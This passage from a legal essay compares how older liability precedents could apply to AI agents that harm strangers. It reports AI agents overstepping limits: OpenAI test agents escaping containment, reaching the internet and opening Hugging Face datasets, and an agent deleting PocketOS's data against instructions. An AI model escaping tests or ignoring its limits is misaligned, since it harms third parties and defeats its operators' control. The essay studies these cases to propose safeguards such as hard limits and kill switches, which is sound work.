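Section 5 has a clear advantage over the hacking laws because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. The FTC would still have to show that consumers were injured, and the best-known victim is a company. It could point to Hugging Face's users, whose datasets the agents opened, or, if California's allegations are right, to the people whose names and birth dates the agents reached.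 It would then have to show that the injury was substantial, which may be difficult if nobody misused the data.

Deception could be easier to prove than unfairness. The FTC would have to show that a company misled consumers about something that mattered to them, such as how safely it tests its models, but not that anyone was injured. The FTC's demand for marketing materials suggests that it is considering a deception claim. But like California's claim about OpenAI's assurances, a deception claim would do less to define reasonable care than an unfairness complaint, which would have to list the precautions the company failed to take.

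### Enforcement compared with jury verdicts

The FTC can move faster than a private plaintiff, at least at first. It demanded documents three months after the July attack, without filing a lawsuit or waiting for Hugging Face to decide whether to sue. A company that settles can be under an order fairly soon, as Equifax was less than two years after it announced its 2017 data breach. The FTC loses this advantage if the company fights. Wyndham settled in 2015 over break-ins that began in 2008, and LabMD's case ended ten years after Tiversa found the file. Jury trials may not be quicker, and private data-breach suits rarely reach a jury.

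The FTC clearly has more relevant expertise than a jury. Its staff have read the internal records of many hacked companies and can compare one laboratory with another, while a jury hears about only one incident, from two sets of paid experts. But experience with stolen card numbers doesn't show how an agent will behave, so the FTC will depend on outside specialists too.

A single agency should also be more consistent than juries in fifty states, and unlike a jury, it can put its standard in writing before the next accident. Over a longer period it may be less consistent, because its leaders change and a new administration can undo its orders, which it can't do to a final jury verdict. The FTC's order against Rytr became final in December 2024 and would normally have lasted 20 years, but the FTC set it aside after one year, according to its own headline, "in Response to the Trump Administration's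 AI Action Plan".

The FTC is now unusually exposed to politics. President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. In July 2026 the remaining commissioners voted 2–0 to approve a proposed policy statement on AI systems' outputs (PPC Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*). A presidential order had directed the FTC to publish such a statement (Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). Ferguson co-chairs the White House task force while his agency investigates the companies the task force deals with. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the FTC, has called reform of the FTC's consent orders a priority (VanDruff and Cahill (2026), in *FTC Oversight Hearing*).

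Using existing law against AI companies has some support across political parties. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it brought the Rytr case, also wants the agency to do this, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). A complaint about an open test network would probably survive a change of chairman better than one about how people might use a writing tool.

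An FTC order would do little for Hugging Face, because the FTC Act doesn't let victims sue and the agency's power to recover money for them is limited. The FTC would probably be most useful for producing the first detailed list of precautions for running agents, which juries could then consider. Judges often won't let a plaintiff use the defendant's own settlement to prove that it was careless. A complaint and order against a different laboratory would be easier to use, as evidence that the defendant had been warned. Jurors should still remember that the list would partly be the agency's estimate of what a jury would call careless, since the judges in *LabMD* thought the FTC had taken its idea of unfair security from the law of negligence.

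## Testing which precedents from other industries transfer

No jury has yet decided what care the operator of an agent owes a stranger, so lawyers on both sides will argue from older technologies. Courts are used to this. Hand's opinion about tugs without radios later helped a patient win a case about an eye test. But an analogy can mislead, because an agent may resemble a self-driving car or a guard dog in ways that have nothing to do with anyone's carelessness. Five questions help to decide how much of a precedent carries over:

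1. Could the operator see what the machine was doing and stop it in time?
2. Was there a record of earlier accidents?
3. Was the victim a stranger?
4. Was the harm physical or financial?
5. Did an insurer or regulator collect the lessons?

Control matters because failing to do the impossible isn't careless. Earlier accidents show what a reasonable person would have anticipated. Unlike a stranger, a customer can choose a supplier and bargain over the risk. A stranger who has lost only money often has no claim under the economic loss rule. An insurer or regulator that studies many accidents can use them to draw up a list of precautions.

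In the July attack, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but wasn't watching them closely enough to know that it should. The accident record consisted of a few weeks of internal warnings. The main victim was a stranger whose losses were probably financial. Regulators began collecting the lessons only after the attack.

A court can borrow a precaution from any industry whose operators had similar control over their machines, even if the victims were quite different. It can borrow a rule about who pays only if the victims and losses are also similar.

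### Automated trading

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In July 2012 a technician copied new code onto the servers that sent its orders to the market, but missed one of the eight, which still held an old program. Knight had stopped using that program in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter the program used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the program.

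On August 1 the new code went live and activated the old program, which kept sending orders because it did not register that they had been filled. It made over 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

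In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5. It requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. Unlike most rules that use the word "reasonable", it also names some of the controls. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, compares Knight's controls with those the rule required. Knight admitted no wrongdoing, paid $12 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant. Courthouse News reported that the case was the first brought under the rule.

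| What the rule requires | What Knight lacked | An equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocks on orders above a preset limit | Its limits could not stop orders | Software that disconnects agents when they exceed a limit on spending or on outside machines contacted |
| Automatic blocks on mistaken or duplicate orders | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it | A check of each risky command against the task the agent was given |
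| Procedures for supervising the system | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect it | A written list of alerts that require a halt |
| Regular review of the controls | After a $7.5 million error in 2011, Knight fixed only that problem | A search for other escape routes after any escape |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive | The certificate mentioned only "processes" | A named executive who confirms that the limits work |

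One of Knight's accounts had a limit of $2 million, but nothing happened when a position exceeded it. By the time Knight stopped the orders, its unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. A limit that only triggers a warning is useless at that speed, and so is an instruction that an agent can ignore, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's data did.

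Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program by name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies lessons from the case to AI agents, calls these emails alerts, but the SEC found that Knight had not designed them as alerts and that staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff watched the positions grow on a screen that didn't show the limits. Engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers. The lesson for operators is to disconnect a malfunctioning system before investigating the cause.

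Naming a responsible executive would make it harder for a company to argue that its knowledge was scattered among teams, as OpenAI in effect did about its agents' message board. If an executive had been required to approve any restart after an escape, someone would have had a reason to ask every team what it knew. But a signature can become a formality. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that its wording was wrong, and the reviews behind it never covered the possibility that the router might malfunction.

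Several papers propose applying these controls to agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of 15 designs for trading agents, suggests that regulators ask anyone who deploys an agent the questions behind Rule 15c3-5. It also advises moving every important limit out of the agent's instructions and keeping a way to interrupt the agent that doesn't rely on the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) similarly recommends that the part of a system that chooses trades be unable to change the limits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes giving agents explicit risk budgets and having independent software monitor them.

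Trading controls transfer well to agents because operators of agents, like trading firms, can't rely on a person to react in time. Choosing the limits is harder for agents. A broker's orders are all measured in shares and dollars, which are easy to cap, but an agent can do serious damage with one command. PocketOS would have needed a block on deletion rather than a cap on the number of commands.

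Knight's case is much less useful for deciding who pays. Knight bore most of the loss itself, and its orders moved prices in ways that helped some other traders and hurt others. Rule 15c3-5 also binds only brokers. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* warns against stretching financial rules beyond their scope, noting that the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. A plaintiff suing an AI laboratory could cite the rule to show that automatic limits are feasible, but not as a law the laboratory broke.

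### Data breaches

*Dittman v. UPMC*, the Pennsylvania case about stolen employee records, shows how a court can recognise a duty of care before anyone has agreed on a standard. The employees said that thieves had used their data to file false tax returns. The trial judge dismissed their claim, reasoning that there were no generally accepted standards for protecting data and that relying on experts and juries to develop them was unworkable. He also feared "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits". An intermediate court agreed, and added that employers should not have to pay for more security when nothing could prevent breaches altogether. Operators of AI agents could make the same arguments today.

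The state's supreme court rejected them. In *Dittman, B., Aplt. v. UPMC*, Justice Baer (2018) saw the case as applying an existing duty to new facts. People who act must take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risks, and UPMC had acted by collecting its employees' data and storing it on computers connected to the internet. The thieves' crime did not excuse UPMC if it should have realised that its weak security invited one. Baer also held that Pennsylvania's economic loss rule does not bar a negligence claim if the duty exists independently of any contract. A stranger who lost only money because of someone's AI agent might therefore have a better claim in Pennsylvania than in California, where the businesses near the leaking gas well recovered nothing.

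The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) called *Dittman* the first decision by a state supreme court to formally recognise such a duty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), a group that supports business defendants, suggested it might become an outlier. Courts have since divided. In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), Georgia's supreme court found no general duty to protect personal information, after a state employee accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of Social Security numbers. But in *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), a federal appeals court applying Georgia law let a former employee of an airport shop chain sue the company over a ransomware attack, relying partly on the duties employers owe their staff. A stranger has no such relationship with an operator, so would do better under Baer's reasoning.

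These rulings do little to define reasonable security. Plaintiffs list the measures a company lacked, such as encryption or two-factor authentication, and the judge decides whether a jury could find the omissions careless. The company then usually settles. UPMC settled for $2.65 million, and Equifax settled within months of a judge's refusal to dismiss negligence claims over its breach. The FTC's complaints usually give lawyers a more detailed list of failures.

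An operator whose agent breaks into a server is in a weaker legal position than a company that failed to keep an intruder out. UPMC, the hospital group, had to guard every route into its network against people it couldn't identify, whereas an operator knows which agents it is running, chooses their access and can switch them off. UPMC could also blame a criminal, but the law doesn't treat an agent as a separate wrongdoer. The argument that no security is perfect is less persuasive from an operator too, because it can postpone running an agent it can't contain, while a hospital group can't do without employee records.

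Both kinds of claim could arise from the July attack. If Hugging Face's customers sued it for failing to protect their datasets, *Dittman* would be a close precedent. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, *Dittman* would support a duty of care but offer little guidance on how to contain an agent.

### Road vehicles

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and badly injured him. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about eleven seconds to react.

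In August 2025 a jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

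Part of the dispute was about SAE J3016, an engineering standard that ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). Autopilot was at Level 2, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Tesla argued that a Level 2 driver decides where to use the system, so Tesla did not have to restrict it to the roads it was designed for. The plaintiffs replied that under the same standard only Level 5 systems have no limits on where they can operate. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) let the plaintiffs' expert tell the jury that the missing restriction was a defect. The court reasoned that even if the driver is responsible, using the system on unsuitable roads may be more dangerous. Tesla's own manual said Autopilot's steering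 was for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let the driver, McGee, use it on a country road with junctions.

Tesla also had a record of McGee's inattention. In three months, the car had switched Autopilot off 23 times because he ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. A developer would have a similar record if its logs showed a customer approving an agent's requests faster than anyone could read them. The developer would then know that the human check had stopped working, and could slow the agent down or suspend the customer's access.

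The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that restricting Autopilot by location, watching drivers with cameras and braking for hazards outside the lane were not industry custom in 2019. It warns that companies will drop useful safety features if including one makes them liable for leaving out others. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025), the expert Missy Cummings had testified that other carmakers already restricted their systems by location. The court order mentions at least two that did. Tesla answered that those systems needed more safeguards because they let drivers take their hands off the wheel. That distinction could matter for AI agents too, since restrictions customary for an agent that runs overnight may be excessive for one whose user watches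 every step.

*Benavides* has limits as a precedent for operators. The plaintiffs sued under product liability for a defective design and poor warnings, so the jury did not decide what a reasonably careful operator would do. The victims also suffered physical injuries. Courts can still apply the principle that a developer can share the blame even when its customer has agreed to supervise. In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed levels for agents, from a user who directs the work to one who only observes it. Courts should treat a level as describing who is supposed to watch the agent, and still ask whether anyone could do so effectively.

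Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately if needed. If the government authorises the vehicle, a named company takes responsibility for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for its driving. The act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself. The government has been aiming to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

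The act requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Parliament took the phrase from the law on careless driving, so British courts have plenty of practice applying it to people. A similar standard for agents might compare a security-testing agent with a careful and competent human tester, much as Ryan Abbott proposed for computers in general, but few jurors know what competent security testers do. The test also governs which vehicles may use the roads and does not decide compensation. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar scheme would suit strangers harmed by agents, but it depends on insurance being compulsory, which it isn't for operators of agents.

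### Aviation

Early flying frightened legislators, and many American states adopted a 1922 model law that made aircraft owners pay for all damage on the ground, however careful they had been. In 1938 the First Restatement of Torts classed flying as an ultrahazardous activity. As flying became common and safer, most states went back to requiring proof of negligence. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane had come down on a garage in Seattle after its engine stopped. Washington's supreme court held that the garage's owner had to prove negligence because flying was no longer abnormally dangerous.

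Ramakrishnan's argument that dangerous AI capabilities will soon be common fits this history. A supporter of strict liability could reply that the law relaxed only after decades of experience, and that agents in 2026 are closer to the aircraft of 1922. I think the history supports strict liability that expires, or that a legislature reviews after some years, more than it supports either side's permanent rule. Aviation also didn't have to return to negligence. Since 1920, Britain has made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault, and its airlines have survived. But these rules protect people from physical harm, so they don't show how courts should treat an intrusion that causes only financial loss.

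Pilots have to watch an autopilot. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a case about a mid-air collision involving an army plane, a federal court held that those in charge of an aircraft under "robot control" must keep a constant lookout. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty indicator light near Miami. Someone had probably switched off the autopilot's altitude hold by nudging the controls. A warning chime sounded, but nobody responded, and the plane descended into the Everglades, killing 101 people. Investigators blamed the crew's failure to monitor the instruments.

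The same duty makes sense for operators, who can't hand a task to an agent and stop paying attention. But a pilot has a licence and years of training, and watches one aircraft. Nobody could have kept such a close watch on the 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanging messages in July. An operator running that many agents has to monitor them with software or run fewer.

Supervision also fails if the designer makes it impossible. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, but MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors. Faulty readings led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, because the crews could not overcome the repeated nose-down commands. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the crashes as a warning for agents. Before the planes could fly again, American regulators required MCAS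 to compare both sensors, limited how often it could act and made sure that pilots could overcome its commands. A developer could similarly make sure that an agent can't restart itself after a person has stopped it.

Independent accident investigation may be aviation's most useful precedent for AI. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings so that other airlines and manufacturers can learn from them, but federal law bars plaintiffs from using the board's reports in damages suits. That keeps the investigation separate from deciding who should pay. A similar board for AI would give operators earlier warning of new risks, although a victim would still have to hire experts to prove the case.

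### Steam boilers

Boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and one commonly cited count is at least 10,000 explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910. In 1864 a boiler burst at a paper company in Schuylerville, New York, flew onto the land of a neighbour named Losee and damaged his buildings. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), the state's highest court held that he could not recover without proving carelessness. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," the court wrote. Companies that make the same argument about AI still have to explain why people like Losee should pay for the damage.

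Insurers did more than the courts to make factory boilers safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began business in 1866 and sent its own inspectors to the boilers it covered. It had a direct financial interest in finding a corroded plate before the boiler burst, and its inspectors learned from accidents at many factories. Legislators acted much later. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers began work on a national code in 1911 and issued it as the 1914 edition. Most other states had no comparable rules until after the engineers wrote theirs, and many then adopted the code as law.

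For steamboats, by contrast, Congress passed a law in 1838, after explosions on board had killed well over a thousand people. The law required inspections and treated a burst boiler as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. The inspections were weak, and Congress had to pass a stricter law in 1852. But a legislature could easily adapt the rule on evidence, so that when an agent enters a stranger's computer, the operator must show that it took care. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction would have a similar effect.

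Weil, Pistillo and colleagues have argued that insurers could play this role for AI by charging careful companies less, but boiler insurers had some advantages. They could test a boiler by filling it with water under pressure, and its condition changed slowly enough for the result to stay useful for months, whereas a developer can update a model overnight. Boiler explosions were also obvious, while the victims of an agent's intrusion may never notice it, so an AI insurer's accident record will have gaps. An insurer could still test safeguards comparable to a boiler's safety valve, such as the block on outside connections and the switch that halts the agents, but it would have to repeat those tests whenever the operator changed the model or the network.

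### Animals

An animal also acts on its own without being legally responsible for what it does. In *May v Burdett* (1846), an English court held a man liable when his monkey bit a woman, because he knew that it bit people. She did not have to prove that he had been careless in looking after it. American courts generally apply strict liability to the keepers of wild animals. For a dog or a horse, the traditional rule depends on whether the keeper knew, or had reason to know, that this animal was more dangerous than others of its kind. (Many states have replaced this with statutes that make owners pay for a dog's first bite.)

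Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed in 2009 that courts treat robots like animals, and Sophia Duffy and Jamie Patrick Hopkins argued in 2013 for applying the law on dogs to self-driving cars. The comparison to animals fits agents better than it fit most machines of that time, because an agent chooses its own steps and its owner may learn how it behaves only by observing it.

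A model's behaviour in tests is good evidence of what its developer knew. OpenAI kept running its agents after first seeing them reach the internet, which in animal law would be like watching a dog jump a fence and putting it back in the same garden. A developer might answer that tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour, often with safeguards switched off, so they reveal little about ordinary use. That is a fair defence if a customer's coding agent causes the harm, but not if the harm happens during another test of the same kind.

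A report about one agent is also evidence about any others running on identical copies of the same model, and there can be thousands of them. One labrador's bite, by contrast, doesn't show that every labrador is dangerous. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that, because of published incidents, anyone deploying an agent already knows or ought to know that it could cause this kind of harm. That seems right for the general risk of an agent exceeding its instructions. Published incidents are weaker proof of a particular model's tendencies, which can change a lot between versions, as they did between Mythos 5 and its successor.

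Courts would also have to decide what counts as abnormal for an agent. If all the most capable models sometimes break out of tests, a laboratory could argue that its model's behaviour is normal for its kind. English law has an answer in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), where frightened horses escaped from their field and ran into a car on a main road. The owners had fenced the field with reasonable care, but the House of Lords still held them liable under the Animals Act 1971 because the horses had behaved as horses do when they panic, and the owners knew that horses can behave that way. The same reasoning fits an agent that, like OpenAI's, starts looking for forbidden routes only when it is stuck on a task.

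Making strict liability depend on knowledge would give developers a reason to test less. The American rule reduces this problem by also covering keepers who had reason to know of the danger, but a company that runs few tests may have little reason to know. Negligence law handles the problem better, because a jury can find that a careful developer would have run the tests. People injured by animals can sometimes bring both kinds of claim. In *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), New York's highest court let a postal worker bitten by a dog sue its owners for negligence as well as under the older strict liability rule. It also left a jury to decide whether the owners should have known the dog was dangerous, given other postal workers' accounts of how it behaved when they came to the house.

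Courts should therefore use an agent's known behaviour to decide how much care its operator had to take, and leave strict liability to legislatures. The rules on liability for animals also mostly cover physical harm, so a stranger with a purely financial loss could not rely on them.

### How the precedents compare

Automated trading is the best source of precautions, because trading firms and operators of agents both need controls that act faster than people can. *Dittman* is the most useful precedent for deciding who pays, because it allows claims for purely financial loss. However, only some states would follow it.

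| Precedent | Could the operator see and stop it in time? | Accident record | Was the victim a stranger? | Main harm | Who collected the lessons? | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents in 2026 | Sometimes, with good monitoring | A few months | Often | Financial | Regulators have begun | |
| Automated trading | Only with automatic limits | Some earlier errors | Mostly not | Financial | The SEC | Automatic limits and a named executive |
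| Data breaches | Often not | Long | Usually not | Financial | The FTC and insurers | A duty for those who create the risk |
| Road vehicles | Yes, if the driver was watching | Long for cars, short for automation | Yes, in *Benavides* | Physical | Safety regulators and insurers | Limits on where a system works, and doubts about nominal supervision |
| Aviation | Usually, if the crew could override the system | Short at first, now long | On the ground, yes | Physical | Accident investigators and regulators | A duty to watch, and independent investigation |
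| Steam boilers | Often, through inspection | Thousands of explosions | Sometimes | Physical | Insurers, then engineers | Inspection as a condition of insurance |
| Animals | Usually | The animal's own history | Often | Physical | Mostly the courts | Known behaviour as a reason for more care |
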